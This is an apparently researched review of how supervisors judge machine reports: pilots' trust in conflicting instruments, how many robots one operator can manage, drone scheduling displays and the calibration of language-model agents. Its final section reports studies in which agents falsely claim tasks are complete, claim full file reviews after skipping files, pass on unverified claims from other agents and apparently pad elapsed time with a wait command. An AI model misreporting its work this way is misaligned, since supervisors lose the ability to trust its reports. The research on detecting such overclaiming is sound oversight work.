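Pilots often have two sources for the same quantity, such as an aid and a gauge, and no one tells them which is wrong when they disagree. Bliss and colleagues recruited 15 airline crews to fly a simulator with two weather pictures, one from the aircraft's own radar and one from the NEXRAD network on the ground. Three crews' data were unusable because the weather program and the simulator had been out of sync. The other 12 crews each met six weather events, which appeared sometimes in both pictures and sometimes in only one. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each event, the crew decided whether to change course, although the simulator kept to the planned route whatever they chose.

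Crews trusted their own radar more than NEXRAD. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence that the weather was really there at 92 when both pictures showed it and at 68 when only NEXRAD did. They were generally cautious, choosing to change course in 189 of the 288 decisions. The crews' decisions matched two airline captains' list of correct answers 171 times, or 59%. Yet the crews' average confidence in their decisions was between 87 and 93 whichever pictures showed the weather.

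Crews weren't always more accurate when the sources agreed. Compared with events that both pictures showed, the odds of a correct decision were about half as high when only the onboard radar showed the weather, and about four times as high when only NEXRAD did, which was where crews felt least sure. One explanation is that crews were much less willing to change course when their own radar was clear, and the captains' answer in those cases was often to carry on. Crews that talked more also made more mistakes, perhaps because difficult cases call for more discussion. Crews made four decisions about each event, and the later ones depended heavily on the first, so the 288 decisions from 12 crews are much weaker evidence than 288 independent decisions would be.

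In a later survey, *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots reported on information conflicts they had met in real flights. Weather was the most common subject. The typical conflict was between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the portable device that replaces paper charts and manuals. Most pilots trusted the certified source, for reasons that included its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data were and what they knew about it. Most also acted on it, partly because they trusted it, partly because their training and the rules required them to, and partly because it showed the more hazardous situation.

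Acting on the more alarming source is reasonable when missing a hazard is far worse than taking a detour, whichever source is more accurate, so a pilot's actions are weak evidence of which source she believed. The survey also records what pilots remember doing, which the engine trial suggests can differ from what they do.

### Is over-reliance a bias?

A supervisor who doesn't check a report that is nearly always right may be using her time well if checking would take her attention from something else. In that case she may not be relying on the machine more than she should, which is what the word "bias" implies. Skitka's results give this view some support. Students with the aid got more right overall, and a student who did only what the aid announced would have scored 88, almost the same as the 88.7 they achieved.

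If the students were saving attention, however, it is unclear where they used it. Those with the aid were no better at keeping the symbol on its target than those without it, and both groups rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great. Checking also took almost no effort, since the gauges and the map were on the same screen and the students knew that the gauges were always right. The students themselves estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Because no real harm was at stake, they might still have thought a glance was not worth the trouble. That is a reason to give more weight to the evidence from the pilots.

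The shutdowns are hard to judge because leaving a burning engine running may be far worse than shutting down a healthy one. A pilot could therefore sensibly act on a message that she thinks is probably false. But when these pilots had time to think, they said that leaving the engine running was safer. The false memories are stronger evidence against the idea that pilots deliberately skipped checks to save effort, because a pilot who had chosen to skip a check would presumably know that she had skipped it.

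On this evidence, watching a reliable machine less closely is largely sensible, but it becomes a failure when conditions change or when a miss would have very serious consequences. Following an instruction that a visible and more reliable instrument contradicts is much harder to defend, particularly if the action can't be undone.

If over-reliance were mainly carelessness, reminders and pressure should reduce it, but the "Verify" prompt made no difference. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this was found only in a later analysis, and the feeling itself may not be the cause, since pilots who feel accountable may differ in other ways. It seems more promising for designers to make checks easier and supply the missing feedback. The commander's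 software could record every forecast beside the actual arrival time, and pick a few reports at random for her to check even when all is going well. For the few actions she can't reverse, a procedure could require a second source that doesn't rely on the same data.

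## One commander over several robots

Checking one robot takes the commander's attention away from the others. The number she can supervise therefore depends on how long each robot can operate without her and how much of her time it takes when it needs help.

### Estimating how many robots one person can manage

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate the limit from two averages. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with it to bring it back to its best. For identical robots that don't depend on one another, the most that one person can manage is the fan-out:

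fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the commander can serve three others while the first works alone, so one commander can handle four robots (a fan-out of 4). In a mixed team, each robot must be able to work alone for at least as long as the commander needs to serve all the others. If two robots need 20 seconds each, a third that can work alone for only 30 seconds can't join them, because serving the other two takes 40 seconds.

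Neglect time depends on the surroundings, the standard of performance the commander demands and how she gives instructions. In simulations with 40 students, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds unattended. Robots that students steered with a joystick, or directed from one junction to the next, had fallen to about zero by then.

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements on single robots predict how a team will do. They used results from 13 people to predict how quickly others could find nine goals in a maze with three robots, then had 24 new participants do the task. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, participants who directed robots junction by junction finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so these participants placed the robots in different areas and ignored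 those with no goal nearby. A commander whose three robots must all reach the checkpoint can't save effort this way.

The formula is more likely to overestimate how many robots the commander can handle. Four robots that each need 20 seconds of her attention in every 80 would keep her busy all the time, with no slack for when two need her at once. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites earlier research that puts the practical limit at about 70% of operating time. Even three of these robots would exceed that, since they would take up 75%.

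Mitchell and colleagues add the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue while the commander deals with another, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. If both are averages per interaction, their formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1.

If a robot waits 5 seconds in the queue and another 15 seconds because the operator hasn't noticed it needs attention, the fan-out in the example drops from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, or two robots in practice. In their experiment with four simulated drones, most of the waiting occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. They conclude that the need to keep track of events sets a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

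The quality of a robot's reports also has its largest effect on unnoticed time. The original formula assumes that the commander returns to each robot when its neglect time runs out, but she has to learn from reports when that happens. If a stuck robot keeps sending "arrival in 12 minutes", she may leave it waiting even though she has time to help. A gradual decline is harder to spot than a sudden failure because each report looks much like the one before.

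### The chance that all three arrive in time

Each of the commander's three robots has a 77% chance of arriving within 15 minutes. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three do so is

0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.46.

She should therefore expect at least one robot to arrive late on more than half of such missions, although all three labels read "arrival in 12 minutes". With the same log-normal journey times, the median arrival time for the last robot is 15.3 minutes. To be 90% sure that all three have arrived, she would have to allow 20.7 minutes, compared with 17.6 for one robot.

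The robots may share a cause of delay, however. Suppose it rains on a quarter of missions, and each robot has a 32% chance of arriving in time in the rain and a 92% chance otherwise. Its overall chance is still 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 92% = 77%, but the chance for the group changes:

| Robots that arrive in time | Independent delays | Shared risk of rain |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 46% | 59% |
| Two | 41% | 20% |
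| One | 12% | 12% |
| None | 1.2% | 7.9% |

Rain makes the robots tend to succeed or fail together. This improves the odds if the mission needs all three. But if one robot with medicine would be enough, it makes total failure more than six times as likely, so sending three robots along the same valley gives less protection than it seems to.

One robot's delay can also make another's less likely, for example when only one robot at a time can cross a narrow bridge. If each of the three robots has a 77% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all three do could be anywhere from 31%, if no two are ever late on the same mission, to 77%, if they are always late together. The commander can't tell from the robots' separate forecasts where in this range her mission falls. Her computer would have to calculate the chance from a model of what the robots share, such as the weather, the route and the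 radio link.

When delays share a cause, one robot's delay is also evidence about the others. In the rain example, if robot 1 is late and the commander knows nothing else about the weather, there is a 74% chance that it is raining, and her estimate for robot 2 should fall from 77% to 48%. If the delays were independent, her estimate should stay at 77%.

### Four drones and four kinds of schedule support

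Software could take over some of this work by checking all the robots' schedules at once for problems. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested this kind of help with 12 people recruited for their drone, military or flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets within set time windows. One 30-minute session had 7 unexpected events, such as a new target or a new danger area, and another had 13.

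If a drone was going to be late, or too many tasks were about to coincide, the participant could ask for a later time window. A request made at least 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline had no chance. Three people used each of these displays:

| Display | Support |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and predicted arrival times |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline |
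| Active | The timeline, with likely busy periods highlighted and suggestions for which time windows to delay |
| Super-active | The timeline, with drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the participant cancelled the action |

Scores did not differ between the displays in the quieter session. In the busier one, people with the active display did significantly worse than people with the other displays, even though it was meant to spread out their work. They requested more delays than the others, and each request took time. The software suggested changes to one drone's schedule at a time, so removing one conflict could create another later. Participants kept trying to perfect the whole schedule instead of attending to the drones that needed them at that moment.

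The display highlighted all predicted busy periods in the same way, although those in the next five minutes were very likely to happen and those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. Cummings and Mitchell report that participants allowed for this difference when they had time, but treated all the predictions as equally likely when they were under pressure. (One line in their list of conclusions reads as the opposite, apparently because a "not" is missing.) They attribute the change under pressure to the lack of any visual sign of uncertainty. That is plausible, but no group had a display with such a sign, and the conclusion rests on three people's behaviour. Still, a commander would be wise to distrust a map that marks a robot in the same red whether its chance of being late is 30% or 90%.

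The super-active display used management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects, and participants had up to 30 seconds to stop each action. Occasionally a message removed a target from the list. Drones wrongly destroyed eight such targets over the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier sessions. People with the super-active display best understood what was currently happening, yet their drones destroyed more wrong targets than those of the passive and active groups.

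Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias. The evidence is weak, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant and the manual group made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. People in the manual group fired every weapon themselves, so over-reliance on automatic firing can't explain their mistakes. Perhaps the manual group missed the messages because it was too busy, and the other group missed them because it had stopped checking.

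Participants coped in different ways once they had more to do than they could manage. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let a drone stray slightly into a danger area. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed, and missed six targets. He eventually sent two drones home, but by then the mission was badly compromised. These are only two people, but their results suggest that an overloaded commander should decide which robot to neglect rather than lose track of one by accident.

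### Trying out a change before making it

The active display had encouraged people to keep making adjustments, so its designers looked for a way to show what an adjustment would do. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, gave each drone a small grey rectangle beside its timeline. Triangles grew from the left side when the drone would be late for a target, and from the right when its tasks clashed with another drone's. When a participant selected a target, yellow triangles showed which problems would remain or appear if she delayed it.

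Fifteen students and young professionals, none with military experience, managed the same kind of mission. Five had only a timeline. Five had a view that showed how a delay would affect the schedule of the drone involved. The other five had a view that showed the effects on all four drones and let them combine several delays.

People with the one-drone view scored significantly higher than the other two groups and kept better track of the mission. The four-drone view was no better than the plain timeline, although its answer was more complete. A single selection could change the triangles for every drone, and participants switched selections on and off to work out what had changed. Brzezinski and Cummings conclude that the one-drone view supplied just enough information for a good decision under time pressure.

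The groups were small, though, and the best performer overall, who had the one-drone view, reported hardly using it and doing the same reasoning mentally. In a group of five, one such person can raise the average without any help from the display. To address the earlier failure to show uncertainty, the researchers had also added a bar to all three displays, rating the chance of getting a delay as low, medium or high. Because every participant had the bar, the experiment can't show whether it worked.

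The best performers mostly dealt with late arrivals and left the clashes alone. A drone that was going to be late would certainly miss its target unless someone acted, while a clash meant only that a busy period might follow. A display for the commander could similarly separate robots that will miss the deadline on their present route from those that might.

### Catching up after an interruption

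A commander who has spent two minutes with robot 1 must find out what has happened to the others. Supervisors are known to handle such interruptions poorly. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) cites a study in which supervisors failed to return to their earlier activity after almost half of interruptions.

One tool was built for a military commander in charge of a team of drone operators who protect ground forces. It kept a timeline with a bookmark for each important change, such as an attack on the convoy or the loss of a drone. After an interruption, the commander could scan the timeline and select a bookmark to see the details on the main map.

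In a user study, people took longer to resume the task with a tool that included a timeline of changes than without it, but they made more accurate decisions, especially in complex situations. People without military experience tended to benefit more than those with it. The extra time presumably went into reading the timeline, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon the commander must act. A commander deciding whether to send a replacement robot has time to read what changed, but stopping a robot at the edge of a ditch requires seeing the current situation at once.

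The tool's cost and benefit both enter the fan-out formula. Suppose that reading the timeline raises the commander's interaction time from 20 to 25 seconds, but cuts the time that a robot waits unnoticed from 15 seconds to 5. With the same 5 seconds of queueing, the fan-out rises from 2.5 to 60/35 + 1 = 2.7. If the timeline saved only 3 seconds of unnoticed waiting, it would fall to 2.4. (These figures are invented to show the trade-off, and do not come from the study.)

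For three robots, such a timeline could record changes in the forecasts as well as events. An entry like "robot 2: chance of arrival by minute 15 fell from 77% to 40%, position unchanged for three minutes" would show the commander how far the forecast fell and why. If she saw only the current 40%, she would have to remember the earlier figure to know that it had fallen.

### Whether one bad robot lowers trust in the rest

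If robot 1's reports prove unreliable, the commander has to decide how much to believe robots 2 and 3. Psychologists call it system-wide trust when a person forms one judgement of all the machines, and component-specific trust when the person judges each machine on its own record. Earlier laboratory studies found a "pull-down" effect, in which one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in others that worked well.

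Shaw (2022) looked for the same effect among drones in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report on research for the US Air Force. 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. They could accept each label or first look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others the first drone was right only 70% of the time. Some students learned the accuracy rates in advance and got feedback after every answer, while the rest got neither.

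Students who were not told that one of the four drones was unreliable trusted all four about equally and checked their labels about equally often. Students who knew which drone was unreliable trusted it less than the others. But they were only slightly more accurate overall, and their performance varied across the drones in much the same way, so they evidently did not make full use of what they knew.

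A supervisor who spreads her checks evenly wastes most of them if the errors all come from one drone. Suppose four drones each send 10 reports, and the only errors are three in the first drone's reports. She will find 0.75 errors on average if she checks 10 of the 40 reports at random, but all three if she checks the first drone's 10.

Shaw interprets the equal ratings as system-wide trust. They could also mean that many uninformed students had not worked out which drone was making the mistakes, since they could only find out by looking briefly at a photograph. Because informed students received both the accuracy rates and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two led them to trust the drones differently.

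Letting doubt spread from one robot to the others is not always a mistake. In Shaw's experiment the other three drones were perfect, so distrusting them had no benefit, but four drones of the same type might well run the same faulty software. If the commander's robot 1 is late because of mud on a track that all three robots use, she has good reason to lower her estimates for the others, as in the rain example, but she has almost none if the cause is a flat tyre. Reporting the cause of a delay, and not only that a robot is late, would therefore help her judge all three.

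### Fleets of 40 and 80 robots

Systems from 2026 go far beyond a fan-out of three or four because the operator approves tasks for groups of robots and leaves individual robots to software. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for accidents at a chemical plant. The operator's screen shows fires, casualties and leaks that the robots' cameras detect. Language models generate a sequence of steps for each task, in an order that formal rules allow. The operator confirms or corrects both the detections and the steps.

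In one 11-minute simulation, a single operator supervised 40 robots in five groups as they completed 41 tasks. The researchers designed the system to limit the operator to sparse, high-level input, but the operator performed 140 operations on the interface, about one every five seconds. At that rate, an operator has little time to question a report. Human verification was still important to plan quality, which fell from a score of 9.8 to 5.9 when the researchers removed it.

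Chen and colleagues also had 18 volunteers plan both with the system and manually. The system cut non-specialists' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds and raised the quality of plans. In the abstract, the researchers report a 49% reduction in physiological stress, but in the results that figure comes from a workload questionnaire, and they report an 11.2% reduction in stress.

These measurements show that supervising became quicker and easier, but not whether the volunteers could tell a correct report from a wrong one. Testing that would require giving them some wrong reports and counting how many they caught. The closest evidence is that the three volunteers with relevant professional experience interacted with the system more than the others (1.1 times on average against 0.3) and ended up with better plans (scoring 9.8 against 9.0). The non-specialists may have accepted proposals they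 should have corrected, though three experts are too few to establish this.

*HECTOR*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), puts one operator in charge of 80 simulated robots. The operator can add or cancel missions, change deadlines and priorities, and move robots between tasks. The interface shows which team has which task, which tasks must wait for others, and a timeline for each team. If two commands conflict, the system shows the conflict and prompts the operator to choose between them. In one simulation, this happened when the operator prioritized one task but gave another task ten of the robots the first one needed.

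The planner also predicts when the current set of tasks will be complete. In that simulation, it first predicted 37.5 seconds. When a new mission added five tasks, the prediction rose to 51.3 seconds. An operator who saw only the two figures could mistake the added work for a delay. The planner revised its plan 12 times in about three minutes, so the operator would also have little chance to compare any one prediction with what happened.

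Single-figure predictions become more misleading as fleets grow. Wang and colleagues' planner uses one estimated duration for each combination of subtask, action and team, but a mission is complete only when its slowest team finishes. If five teams work in parallel and each has the same distribution of journey times as the commander's robot, with a median of 12 minutes, the median finishing time for the last team is 16.8 minutes. Wang and colleagues' simulation results, such as response times and replanning times, show how well the software coordinates the robots, but not how well an operator can judge its predicted finishing times. The operator's judgement also becomes harder to assess by watching as the number of robots rises.

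## When the reporting machine is a language-model agent

A language model is software that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. In a language-model agent, a program lets the model use tools, such as a file search or a booking system, and feeds the results back to it until the task ends. The agent then writes a report for its supervisor, such as "I reviewed all 40 files and found two faults. I am 90% confident that the list is complete."

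A known formula relates a sensor's reading to a physical quantity, and engineers can calculate the reading's uncertainty from measured errors. The agent's report has no such fixed link to the work. The model generates "all 40 files" and "90%" in the same way as the rest of the text. The agent also did the work it describes, so if it overlooked a folder, its report will probably omit it too. However, the program usually keeps a log of the agent's commands and their results, which the supervisor can compare with the report.

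### Where a stated confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Software can also calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, do this for single words by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's pieces. If a model writes "listeria" in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the average logarithm is −0.31. The word's probability is then *e*^−0.31, or 0.73, and its displayed uncertainty is 27%.

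The model computes this probability, but it applies to the wording rather than the claim. If "doctor" and "physician" would both be correct, the model may divide its probability between them, and whichever word it writes will look uncertain. Another method, which takes more computation, is to have the model answer several times and count how many answers agree in meaning.

A computed probability can also be worse than a generated one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model had to pick the piece a person described. The computed probabilities for its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the average gap between probability and observed frequency fell from 44 percentage points to 15.

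### Checking stated confidence against results

The robot that gave every journey a 70% chance showed that calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. The score also needs discrimination, meaning that it is higher for successes than for failures. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

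Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both properties on 100 software repairs in February 2026. After an agent wrote a repair, a second copy of the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other copies estimated the chance of a correct repair before the work began, using the task description and the existing code.

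| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished repair did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones. It may have made them slightly worse at it, but the differences are too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from how hard the task was.

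Estimates made during the work were no more useful for deciding when to step in. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but they fell slightly more for repairs that later succeeded than for those that failed. A supervisor who stopped work whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped many repairs that would have succeeded.

Telling the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence but raised the cost of a check from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by nearly the same amount. Correcting the estimates made without the instruction, using a formula fitted to past results, gave much better calibration. The instruction may have helped the other two models distinguish good repairs from bad ones, but those gains were not statistically significant.

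Asking several models for a prediction can also mislead. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct, mostly because all three models were too optimistic.

Newer results are mixed. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, the average prediction was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, every model's predictions fell, but by less than its success rate did.

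In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for a confidence score after each task. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general research tasks, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

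Calibration may have improved partly because agents now perform better. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is 55 points too confident if it succeeds 35% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 90% of the time. Its scores would still not discriminate between successes and failures, and discrimination has improved least consistently.

### Claims that the work is done

An agent can report completion in its closing message or with a command that tells the surrounding program to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a simulated telephone-support case in which a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model issued the "done" command and the program stopped.

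When a task changes a database, software can compare the agent's claim with the data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines a "false success" as a claim of completion that the data contradict. On a set of tasks with personal apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. If such an agent completed 60 of 100 tasks and reported all 60 as complete, at that rate it would also report about 30 of its 40 failures as complete, and a third of its completion reports would be false. False-success rates ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

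Using a second language model as a judge is a poor substitute for checking the data. The same paper found that such judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete, whether or not it was.

False reports are sometimes easy to expose. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around and handle objects, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress on the task, not even moving closer to its target. A supervisor could catch such a report from the agent's position alone.

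A document review leaves no such trace, so the supervisor has to compare the report with the log. In September 2026, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this for 1,140 reviews by agents built on twelve models (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). The agents had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report how they had scoped the review. All the files were short enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the results of the agent's commands included at least one line found only in that file.

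| Model | Read every file | Disclosed unread files | Did not mention unread files | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

A supervisor who reads only the reports sees 988 that disclose no unread files, of which 622 (63%) come from incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed the researchers' planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

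A language model sorted the reports into these categories, but it received the list of unread files, so it didn't have to infer from the wording what the agent had done. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line. Some agents may have searched for relevant passages instead of opening every file, which can be a sensible way to review, but their reports to the supervisor then claimed more than a search.

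An agent may also hand part of a task to other agents and summarise their reports. Smyth and colleagues required agents to do this in a separate test. The agents read more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 5, acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

### Progress in the middle of a task

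Wang, Wang and Wu also tested whether agents can report how far they have got. In simulated customer service, each message to the customer had to end with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. The researchers found the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation and checking its state. The state is the same for the first two labels, so they accepted either one before the agent had acted.

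| Model | Correct before acting | Correct in mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

These figures come from more lenient scoring than the main test, where GPT-6 Astra scored zero because it wrapped its labels in the wrong format. Software that reads the labels automatically would also have had trouble with that format.

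Older models and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst mid-task, and most of the wrong labels named a stage the task had already passed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were much better mid-task but often reported a completed task as unfinished, possibly because they took "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. That isn't always true when the agent's job is to hand the customer over to a person.

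Claude Opus 5 underreported how much of its work it had completed in customer service and overreported it in the file reviews. To correct for this, a supervisor would need to know how its reports err on the kind of task at hand, because one general discount can't correct both errors.

### Estimates of time

A robot can calculate an arrival time from distance and speed, but a language model has no comparable measurement of itself. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that the model processes text, not elapsed time, and that its prompt doesn't state how fast its computer is running. Generating 200 pieces of text might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. To estimate when it will finish, an agent must also allow for the time its tools take and any steps it has to repeat.

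In *AgentTime* (October 2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take. The tasks included programming, web research and exam questions. They then timed separate runs of the same tasks without a time limit. For each forecast, they divided the larger of the predicted and actual times by the smaller. They used the geometric mean of these ratios as the typical error.

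| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | factor of 3.8 |

By the same measure, the commander's robot with a median journey of 12 minutes and a spread of 0.3 would have a typical error of only about 1.3. The agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so they carry some information. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, so a supervisor with a record of them could remove much of that error by dividing by three.

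Agents were much better at reporting how long a finished task had taken, provided the session contained timestamps. In a test on 23 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with the usual time information and 5.4 after the researchers removed it. Accurate answers thus appear to come from reading the log, which the supervisor's software can read directly.

Elapsed time is also weak evidence of effort. When the researchers asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra's total time was within 5% of the target on 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose logs they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

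The evidence on time estimates is still limited. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed each task only once per agent and used models from only two companies, and runtimes vary with the speed of the provider's computers. Garikaparthi's earlier study used older models and only six multi-step tasks. The agents made all their forecasts before starting work, so the results don't show whether an agent can update its estimate of the time remaining, which is what a supervisor with a deadline most needs.

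### What readers do with stated uncertainty

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty helps people decide what to verify. They had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half of its answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. Each saw one of four versions:

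- One group saw the answer without any uncertainty.
- A second saw one percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. The increase was similar for right and wrong answers. Unshaded words may have looked verified, although the shading reflected only how likely the model was to choose each word.

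The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. On the study's measure, link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. They searched about half as often when the model was right as when it was wrong, so the diagram may have helped them choose what to check. They were also less sure of their own answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

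The versions differed in their level of detail, in the method used to produce the uncertainty, and in how they drew it, so the study can't show which difference caused the effects. The researchers defend this design by arguing that each level of detail requires its own method in practice.

A study of expert quiz players shows that people may give little weight to a confidence score when they have other evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 players in 24 matches, working with 16 agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided whether to switch.

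The agents' confidence scores only weakly predicted switching. The researchers judged from recordings of the teams' discussions that the teams based 55% of their decisions on agreement between the agents, 35% on the players' own knowledge, and only 2.2% on confidence scores. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3% of the time. The players were probably wise to give the scores little weight, because the agents came from different builders and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

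The teams did well overall. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an agent picked at random. Agreement could still mislead them. If a team's wrong answer matched one agent's, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. (The paper also reports that decisions to follow agreement were always right, which is hard to square with its finding that teams sometimes gave up a correct answer when both agents agreed on a wrong one.)

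In another part of the game, agents could answer without consulting the team, and players could switch off this ability. Their decisions depended most on how accurate an agent had recently been. Eight of the nine teams gained points by switching agents off, although they usually did so later than was best. These players got immediate feedback, which also helped people learn to correct a miscalibrated score in the experiment with coloured dots.

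Expressing doubt in words can help people judge a model's reports if the doubt appears where the model is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked them whether the model had picked the intended piece. With only the model's usual message, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. In one version, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt on moves they knew were wrong. With that version, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

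No real agent can identify its mistakes so perfectly. When the researchers placed the doubts according to the model's uncertainty, which detected errors only slightly better than chance, the doubts could do more harm than good. People deferred to the doubts without making better decisions.

### A record of repeated runs instead of a self-report

If an agent's statements about itself are a poor guide, a supervisor could rely on a record of its test results instead. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also with reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. They want developers to publish these reliability results alongside accuracy. A display could use them to show "succeeded in 41 of 50 test runs on tasks of this kind" instead of "I am 90% confident".

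Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their runs over 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds on 80% of its runs of every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A supervisor can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but any run by the second may fail. Consistency was low across the models in the study, including the newest.

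This information is expensive to collect. At list prices, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's 666 runs without a requested duration cost about $10,000, or $15 each. At that rate, running 222 tasks five times for one agent would cost about $16,700. Five runs are also too few to tell us much about any one task, because an agent that succeeds 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 95% of runs of a task would take 59 runs without a failure, which would cost nearly $900.

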